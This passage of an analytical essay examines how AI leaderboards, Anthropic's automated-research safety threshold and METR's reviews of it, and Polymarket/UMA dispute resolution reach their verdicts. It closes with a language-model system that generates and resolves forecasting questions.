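where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 27, c is about 2.0. With σ = 10 points, the best of 27 identical models is therefore expected to score about 20 points too high. The bias grows slowly with the number of tests. It is about 6 points for two variants, 15 for ten and 22 for fifty.

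A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3,325 votes and a 95% confidence interval that implies a standard error of about 6. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, a standard error of 10 corresponds to about 1,150 votes, slightly more than the 1,000 that Arena requires before it lists a model. A 20-point head start would be useful, since 20 points separated first place from fifth in November 2026.

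To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer who may publish the better of two scores still benefits from the noise.

Arena's reply is stronger against the study's simulations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The two figures must rest on different assumptions, because the gain rises with the number of variants. Arena points out that the size of the effect depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose this spread. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,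 which is close to what the formula predicts for that many votes.

Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If the chosen variant had 1,150 votes when its developer picked it and then receives another 1,150, the expected 20-point bias falls to 10, and it keeps shrinking with more votes. The bias therefore matters most at launch, when companies advertise their scores and traders react to them.

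However, real variants seldom please voters equally. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the measurement error is again 10. The winner's expected score is then about 36 points above the average variant's true rating. About 11 of those points are luck and will disappear as new votes come in, but the other 25 are a real advantage that will remain no matter how many votes are added. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is right only if the variant voters prefer is also the best for other purposes.

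### Practising on the voters' questions

Developers also learn from each battle what people on Arena ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Developers can collect more data by entering private variants. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

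These requests are useful partly because they repeat. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much training on them might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a rival model rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, all three scored between 64% and 67%, and the copy with no Arena data did best.

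Arena objects that no human voted in this experiment. That is a good reason not to convert the result into Arena points, since the judge may have rewarded imitation of Arena's style more than people would. But performance improved on familiar requests and not on general knowledge, as one would expect from a model that learns the test. ArenaHard's scores have also correlated closely with the human rankings.

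The parties disagree less about the data shares than they seem to. Arena accused the study of leaving out open-weight models and put the share for all open models at 40.9%. The study's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers who wrote the study work for Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained that the site was showing its model too rarely. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

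### What Arena changed

Arena denied having a secret policy, pointing out that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It also noted that it had tested nine of Cohere's unreleased models. But it agreed to state openly that any developer may test several variants. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release.

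Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also addresses the Llama problem. A developer who wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, when the official list had 47.

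"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly called for Arena to publish every score and bar developers from withdrawing any. It also suggested a limit of about three variants at a time. Under Arena's policy, developers may still test as many variants as Arena has room for, receive the results privately and withdraw those they don't want.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained that Arena's first replies avoided this point. He proposed a footnote for each leading model that lists how many variants its developer tested and what the others scored. This would take Arena little work, and readers could estimate the bias by putting N and the vote counts into the formula above. Developers might object because the list would also reveal failed experiments.

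### Removing style from the score

Arena had started to deal with voters' tastes before the Llama episode. LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of an answer to the Bradley–Terry calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In effect, a longer answer gets a rating of its own. The log-odds that model i beats model j become

ln πᵢ − ln πⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

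where each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes, estimated from all the battles together.

Suppose model A beats model B in 57% of votes, a lead of 49 points, and A's answers are usually twice as long. If the other battles show that this difference in length alone produces a 57% win rate, the adjustment attributes all 49 points to length and rates the two models equally, so a developer gains nothing by padding answers.

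The adjustment covers only the features Arena counts. The original four did not include emoticons, flattery or a confident tone, so a developer could use those instead. Some answers are long because they explain more, and adjusting for length alone can discount these along with the padded ones. The adjustment also doesn't establish whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena (2026) launched a separate ranking that also adjusts for factual accuracy.

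Voters' tastes also vary with the task. Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, so in August 2025 it turned style control off by default for the search ranking while it studied this. In May 2026 it added votes from a new format, in which the site turns an ordinary chat into a battle. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases in the same way as for style.

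A contract has to specify which table it uses, because adjusting for style can change the order. In April 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was joint second without style control and fourth with it. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that traders could bet on the adjusted table for December 2025, and describes that table as Arena's default. Most of the money has gone to contracts on the unadjusted table, so a trader who opens Arena's page may see a different ranking from the one that decides their contract.

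Even "style control off" became less precise once Arena offered other adjustments. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* gives the exact page address and adds "Adjustments: None". This settles which table counts, but traders are then betting on the version in which long, heavily formatted answers help most.

### The ranking in late 2026

Google's models held the top three places on November 22. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520 points, seven behind Carbon, and Gemini 4 Neon had 1,512. Meta's Muse Wonder had the same rounded score as Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 1,507. Anthropic had won Polymarket's monthly contract from February to September, and Google won October's. On November 24, traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning November's too. Polymarket's October contract drew $4.2 million in trading, down from $36.3 million in December 2025.

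Since July, Arena has used AutoEval, a model it trained to predict human preferences, to rank new models before people have voted on them. Arena says this takes under an hour, and it labels the scores until enough human votes replace them. Polymarket's monthly contracts exclude models with that label, but the rules of its *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* contract do not. That contract is settled from the same ranking, also at noon, on December 31. If a model with only automated votes were first then, this contract and a monthly one settled at the same time could resolve to different companies.

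Arena's page describes its text ranking as a test of which model is best at "everyday chat", a narrower claim than the contracts' "best AI model". The leading models have become hard to tell apart at that task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, added this autumn, has 1,502 points, and its Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has 1,503.

One could also rank models by how much people use them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested this in 2025, pointing to OpenRouter, a service that lets businesses switch easily between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was then first on OpenRouter by monthly use and 20th on Arena. Businesses that pay for answers have reason to care whether the answers work, so style alone should sway them less. But usage also depends on price, and Willison notes that one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

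Arena's own ranking of AI agents, launched in June, uses signals from what people do, such as whether they download the resulting files or have to ask again. These signals are harder to influence with headings and emoticons, but they still need interpretation. In October Arena found that its simple rules for spotting failed computer commands had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. It replaced the rules with an LLM judge, and many models changed position in the ranking.

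## A safety threshold judged by a company's own staff

Anthropic came to rely on judges because its models had become too capable for its tests to measure. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which it plans stronger safety measures. One of them concerns AI that automates AI research or greatly speeds it up. During 2026, Anthropic, a group of its employees and METR (the organisation behind the study of code maintainers) all gave opinions on how close the company was to that threshold.

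### Why the tests stopped deciding

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes three concerns about automated research. Automated research could give one country a sudden lead in military technology. Models that did most of the research could cause enormous harm if they developed dangerous goals, and automating AI research could accelerate AI progress. The threshold was the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI.

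Anthropic tested for full automation indirectly, by asking whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4. A firm no would rule it out, because a model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace a whole laboratory.

Failing research exercises is good evidence that a model can't do a researcher's job, but passing them is weak evidence that it can, because the job includes much that the exercises leave out. Opus 4.6 got full or nearly full marks on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6. The person who designed the tests chose that cutoff by judgment. lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes Anthropic's admission that most of its automated evaluations "no longer provide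 useful evidence" for ruling out the higher level of autonomy.

The model still failed more than half of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, but fixing bugs is a small part of research. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. That left a staff survey as the main evidence.

### Sixteen answers

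Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. It included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. Some respondents had used earlier versions of the model for part of the time.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks), could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

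Five of the 16 initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The *Risk Report* says that no participants thought the model met the threshold.

Staff also said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Nobody thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one.

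Anthropic inferred from this that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and so judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be "very low". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but was alarmed that Anthropic had based the decision on an employee survey when its usual methods no longer worked.

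### METR's objections

METR examined this reasoning using unpublished material from Anthropic, including the survey's questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) objects most strongly to the coarse answers. Anthropic would have received the same 16 answers whether every respondent had put the chance of a drop-in researcher at 0.1% or at 45%, which few people would call very low.

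The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample, 16 firm noes would still be consistent with about a fifth of the staff disagreeing. The five initial dissenters are 31% of the sample, which is consistent with 11% to 59% of the staff. These percentages are shares of people who hold an opinion, not probabilities that the model could do the job.

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter safety level at issue, and respondents read in the opening that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the sample size minor issues.

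METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured the five heavily, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even a gentle follow-up would have biased the result, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Someone who had answered yes after misreading the question could correct the mistake, but someone who had answered no after misreading it was not asked again. In the error model, this lowers the false-yes rate without raising the true-yes rate. Contacting five of the other eleven as well would have shown whether the noes were more stable than the yeses.

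One of the five never answered directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The published "none" was therefore wrong, though correcting it barely changes the balance of opinion.

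METR also had its own evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their work. In a trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools made them faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much Opus 4.6 helped anyone. But Anthropic's staff had to estimate what a new model could do with software nobody had yet built, which seems harder than estimating one's own speed, as the programmers did. METR was especially sceptical of such estimates from people who had not used the model much.

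The review's other main objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the staff's answers. If AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. The threshold's wording included dramatic acceleration, but sixteen correct answers that AI could not replace a junior researcher would not rule it out.

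### The right conclusion on the wrong evidence

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original *Risk Report*.

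A verdict can therefore be right even when the procedure behind it is poor. But Anthropic could not have used the evidence from months of public use when it decided to release Opus 4.6. If the model had been more capable than the staff believed, that evidence would have come too late to change the decision.

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents give any percentage. It asked for a larger sample, neutral wording and a description of how much each respondent had used the model. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on research.

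Anthropic received METR's list of disagreements in March and two versions of the review in April. METR wrote the second version expecting Anthropic to revise the *Risk Report* to disclose the missing direct answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. Both changes make the report more accurate, but neither addresses the coarse options or the small sample.

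### A new threshold

In July Anthropic adopted a version of its policy with a more specific threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model capable of replacing the company's entire research staff, engineers included, at a competitive price. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. The second route has further conditions:

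- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling;
- automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it;
- the trend must seem likely to produce still more acceleration if it continues.

The policy warns that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how large the difference may be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic. In her account, models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Write T for the growth that comes from training compute and R for the growth that comes from research. If T stays the same, total growth doubles only when research speeds up by a factor of

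k = 2 + T/R.

Cotra puts this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, depending on whether compute contributes half as much as research or just as much. Research also needs computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up research by a factor of k takes k² times as much labour, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 to allow for more uncertainty. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

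The median respondent to February's survey estimated that AI had doubled the labour of Anthropic's researchers. Under the same model, such a doubling would have sped up research by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by only 21–28%. So an employee could accurately report doubled productivity while the company was still far from the threshold.

### Just under two

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. According to a summary carried by Webull (2026), Claude by then wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software. Anthropic rated the risk low and judged that it had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than before because its tests were saturating. The public report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

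METR read both the public and private versions, and thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below 2, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

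The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

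### What METR could see in November

METR had meanwhile started a much closer investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

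The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

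These measurements all use tasks with clear answers. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing what to research, may have been slower, and the employees surveyed in February had named vague work as one of Opus 4.6's main weaknesses.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Some had estimated AI's speed-up to be as high as 12 times in informal polls on the company's messaging system. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR gave these polls little weight because respondents had put little thought into their answers. Cotra points out that 12 is surprisingly close to her own calculation of about 10. Since her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, the match only weakly supports either figure.

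Outsiders cannot follow most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the danger that the threshold exists to manage. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

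### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the threshold as a risk to investors. In an amendment on November 2, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it did not consider to have met the threshold. In a second amendment a day later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

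These statements are compatible, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. It is also reasonable to let expectations count, because benchmarks measure research that has already happened. A company that waits for them to prove a doubling will make its safety decisions late. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had recognised such accelerations only after they happened.

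The drawback is that nobody outside the company can check the verdict. Zinner observes that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it. METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the material it could not convey because of the redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the best outside support for the company's expectation, which is METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

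Whether Anthropic had also met the threshold on observed progress depends on the baseline. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had met it. As Zinner describes the policy, it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and also with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. The current pace would be about 1.7 times that (2 ÷ 1.2), so Anthropic would fall short on the second comparison.

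### Three judges compared

The judges knew different things and had different stakes in the answer.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 staff, February | Used the model in their own work | Employees of the company they were assessing | Summary of answers; METR saw the questions |
| Anthropic, August and November | All internal data and forecasts | Sells the models and takes on extra duties at the threshold | The verdict and a brief explanation |
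| METR, November | Internal data and interviews that Anthropic agreed to provide | No payment, but free use of models and access at Anthropic's discretion | Methods and benchmark estimates; most of the key evidence is redacted |

Anthropic's conflict of interest could lead it to declare a danger threshold crossed too late or too early. A company that makes such a declaration invites regulation and criticism, and has to carry out its own plans for that stage, such as recording critical development work and looking for threatening behaviour by people and AI systems, which gives it a reason to delay. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes AI-driven research as the core of the company's business plan, so investors might welcome the news that it was working. Anthropic has also declined to commit to following its stricter recommendations for the whole industry on its own,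 which makes the declaration less burdensome than it might have been. I don't think the public record shows which incentive was stronger.

METR has less at stake, but it needs companies' permission to do this kind of work, and a company may not invite back a reviewer that embarrasses it. The terms of review have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review altogether, though it did not remove anything. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report and was based only on the company's internal version. For the November assessment, METR describes a right for Anthropic to redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

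METR and Anthropic probably make some of the same errors, because METR relied on Anthropic's data and interviews with its staff, and Anthropic's own verdict draws on the same sources. If Anthropic's benchmark records are misleading, both verdicts will be wrong in the same direction. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public information on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A second outside team could examine the same unredacted evidence and reach a verdict before seeing METR's. Comparing the two verdicts would at least measure inter-rater reliability, and Anthropic would not have to publish any secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should obtain the full report.

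### Forecasting the declaration

Someone who predicted in October that AI progress at Anthropic had not quite doubled could easily have been right and still have lost a bet against the company declaring the threshold met. Taken at face value, METR's estimate of 1.9 and its confidence interval imply about a 40% chance that benchmark progress had at least doubled. Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway, using the route that requires only an expectation.

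That route weakens what a declaration reveals about the present. Let the claim be that progress has already doubled, with a prior probability of 40%. Suppose Anthropic would declare the threshold met in 90% of cases where the claim is true and, because expectations count, in 50% of cases where it is false. The probability of a declaration is

q = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66.

After a declaration, the probability that progress has already doubled is 0.36 ÷ 0.66, or about 55%. If the policy allowed only observed acceleration and the false-yes rate were 10%, the probability of a declaration would fall to 42%, and the probability that progress had already doubled, given a declaration, would rise to about 86%. The announcement on November 10 is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's forecasts than of what its models had achieved by then.

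A forecaster also has to predict how the policy will change. The February survey was about replacing an entry-level researcher, but by August the question was whether progress had doubled. If someone had forecast in February that Anthropic would "meet its research threshold" by December, the definition would have changed in July, and the answer would have depended on a clause about expectations in the new text. A question writer can prevent this kind of judge drift, caused by amendments, by naming the version of the policy that counts, although the company may stop issuing verdicts under that version once it is replaced.

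The acceleration itself was hard to predict. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, instead gave a probability of about 31% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027. The company can keep the answer at no by not reporting a crossing, whatever its models can do.

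## Disputed markets and automated resolution of forecasting questions

When a question depends on what a company chooses to report, the company controls the answer. Question writers usually avoid this by naming a public source that no one involved controls. Some contracts, such as those on which AI model is best, even specify the web page, the hour and the rule for ties.

Such sources can still fail. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives several examples in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. One contract took the end date of a US government shutdown from the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the office didn't update its page until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A contract on territory in Ukraine relied on an online map that someone allegedly edited. After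 Venezuela's presidential election, Nicolás Maduro was the winner according to official information, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so someone had to decide which account to use to resolve the contract.

Disputes are hard to predict from a question's wording. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which traders had disputed. The models' accuracy in identifying the disputed events ranged from 40% to 57%, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports or slow official confirmation. An experienced question writer might do better than these models, which had only twelve examples to learn from, but no writer can foresee every way events will fail to fit the rules.

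### How Polymarket settles a contract

A winning share on Polymarket pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing. For most contracts, the exchange leaves the decision to UMA, a separate cryptocurrency protocol, which works as follows:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. For the next two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal with a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the proposal stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
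3. A challenge opens another round, with a new proposal and another chance to challenge it.
4. If someone challenges the new proposal too, the question goes to the holders of UMA's token. People post evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours, and the holders then vote for about 48 hours.

A holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens staked. The process takes four to six days. Polymarket can publish "additional context" for a contract after trading has begun. Voters should take this into account, but the context must not change the question's fundamental intent.

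Only about 1.5% of proposed resolutions are challenged, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). But a challenge is cheap for a trader with a large position. If she would collect $100,000 from a different result and risks $1,500 on two challenges to force a vote, she profits on average as long as her chance of winning the vote is above about 1.5%.

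Token holders who vote for the wrong answer lose some of their tokens. No higher authority checks the result, so the wrong answer is in practice the one that loses the vote. Each holder therefore has a reason to vote for the answer she expects the others to choose, which makes a nearly unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is correct than one from a panel whose members could dissent without penalty.

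### "Permanent" peace with Iran

One of Polymarket's largest disputes concerned a contract that would resolve to Yes if the United States and Iran reached a "permanent peace deal" by June 15, 2026. The rules, quoted in The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), required an agreement to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise to signal a lasting end to them. A temporary agreement did not count.

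On June 14 Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal. Within six hours the price of a Yes share rose from 12 cents to more than 80, according to 杨 in *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元*. Someone proposed resolving the market as Yes, and other traders challenged the proposal.

杨 reports in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that supporters of Yes could cite the announcement, which described an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Trump had written that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the two sides had finalised a memorandum.

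Supporters of No pointed to the memorandum's contents. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports that the memorandum committed the two sides to 60 days of negotiations towards a final agreement, and that it was formally signed on June 17, after the deadline. That day Trump called it a memorandum of understanding and said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

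The token holders chose Yes, which had the backing of more than 99% of the voting power while voting was still open. The contract paid out after three days of dispute, and by then its trading volume had passed $120 million.

Both readings of the rules are defensible. Even knowing the memorandum's full text, Howard's clairvoyant could not say whether it described a lasting end to hostilities or a pause for talks. Waiting to see whether the peace lasted would not have helped much either, because the contract was about what the agreement declared in June, and a peace declared permanent can still collapse.

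Traders could keep trading during the dispute. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, notes that they were in effect betting on how the arbitrators would rule. In the error model, the price had become an estimate of q, the chance of a yes verdict. The price that week therefore mostly reflected how traders expected UMA's voters to rule, and was a poor guide to how likely peace was.

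### Strategy's 32 bitcoins

One disputed contract was on whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The company sold 32 bitcoin in May but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing only after the deadline. The dispute was about this late disclosure rather than an ambiguous word.

The contract resolved No after a final vote on June 3, in which 98.6% of the voting power supported that answer, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The clairvoyant would have had no trouble resolving it, because she would have seen the sale. If the contract was about the sale itself, the verdict missed a true case, as with the North Korean missile launch that the Department of Defense wouldn't confirm, but No was correct if the contract was about what the public could establish by May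 31.

The two verdicts are consistent with each other. Voters went by what had been public at the deadline, which was an announcement of peace in one case and no news of a sale in the other. A trader who had guessed this rule would have won both bets, although two cases are weak evidence for a rule.

The analyst Eric Conner, quoted in The Defiant, says large holders "weaponize ambiguous rules" to save their own positions, and he wants automatic settlement instead. Polymarket already settles contracts on short-term price movements this way, using a program that compares two figures from a fixed price feed. This method would be hard to extend to the Iran contract, because no feed reports whether a peace is permanent.

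### Voters with money on the result

UMA does not stop people from voting on contracts in which they have a stake. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket contracts that had gone to a vote. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets, and all of those voters chose the outcome that would pay them.

This shows that the conflict of interest is common, but not that it changed any results, because someone who honestly believes the answer is Yes will both bet on Yes and vote for it. One might still expect a few honest voters to change their minds during the debate and vote against their bets. If that happened in one contract in ten, the chance of seeing no case in 36 contracts would be only about 2%. But trading continues, so a voter who changes her mind can sell her shares before she votes, and the data would then not show her voting against her own bet.

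Voting power is also concentrated. A Wall Street Journal investigation, cited by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed contracts. In the Iran case, a losing trader calculated that seven of the 565 voters held more than half the votes. NEWSru.co.il reports that at least three wallets had both bet on Yes and voted for it.

If more than 99% of the voting power in the Iran vote went to Yes, then nearly all the smaller holders' tokens did too, and the result would have been the same without the seven largest holders. Those seven may still have influenced how the others voted, since the others stood to lose tokens by ending up in the minority. Barron's describes a contract whose price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a Yes vote on Discord.

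In July 2026 two investors sued Polymarket over the Strategy contract. They say Polymarket resolved the market wrongly even though the company's own filing disclosed the sale, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026). The suit also alleges that the process for establishing the truth can be manipulated, according to Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026). The second allegation matters for far more contracts than the first but is harder to prove, because a court would have to distinguish voters who wanted to be paid from voters who read the rules strictly.

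On its website, Polymarket calls UMA's token holders "an impartial arbiter". UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, was more guarded, telling DL News before the disputes of 2026 that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion". Suspicion offers little protection when wallets are anonymous and votes count even if the voter is suspected. The protocol's main defence is that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote is supposed to cost more than anyone could gain from it. That protects against outsiders who have to buy the tokens, but much less against holders who already own them.

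Kalshi relies instead on its own staff, who check outcomes against sources specified in advance and send unclear cases to a review committee. Traders know who is responsible for a bad decision, but they have to trust one company.

### A resolver made of language models

Companies that test AI forecasters want a new kind of judge for a different reason. People take too long to write and resolve the hundreds of questions that a useful test needs. A single question gives very little evidence about whether a forecast of 70% was better than one of 60%, because the event either happens or doesn't.

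*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company FutureSearch that uses language models to generate and resolve forecasting questions. AI agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated each question, and the system kept only those with the top rating for quality, for lack of ambiguity and for how certainly another agent would be able to resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

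In January, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke those ties. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled five.

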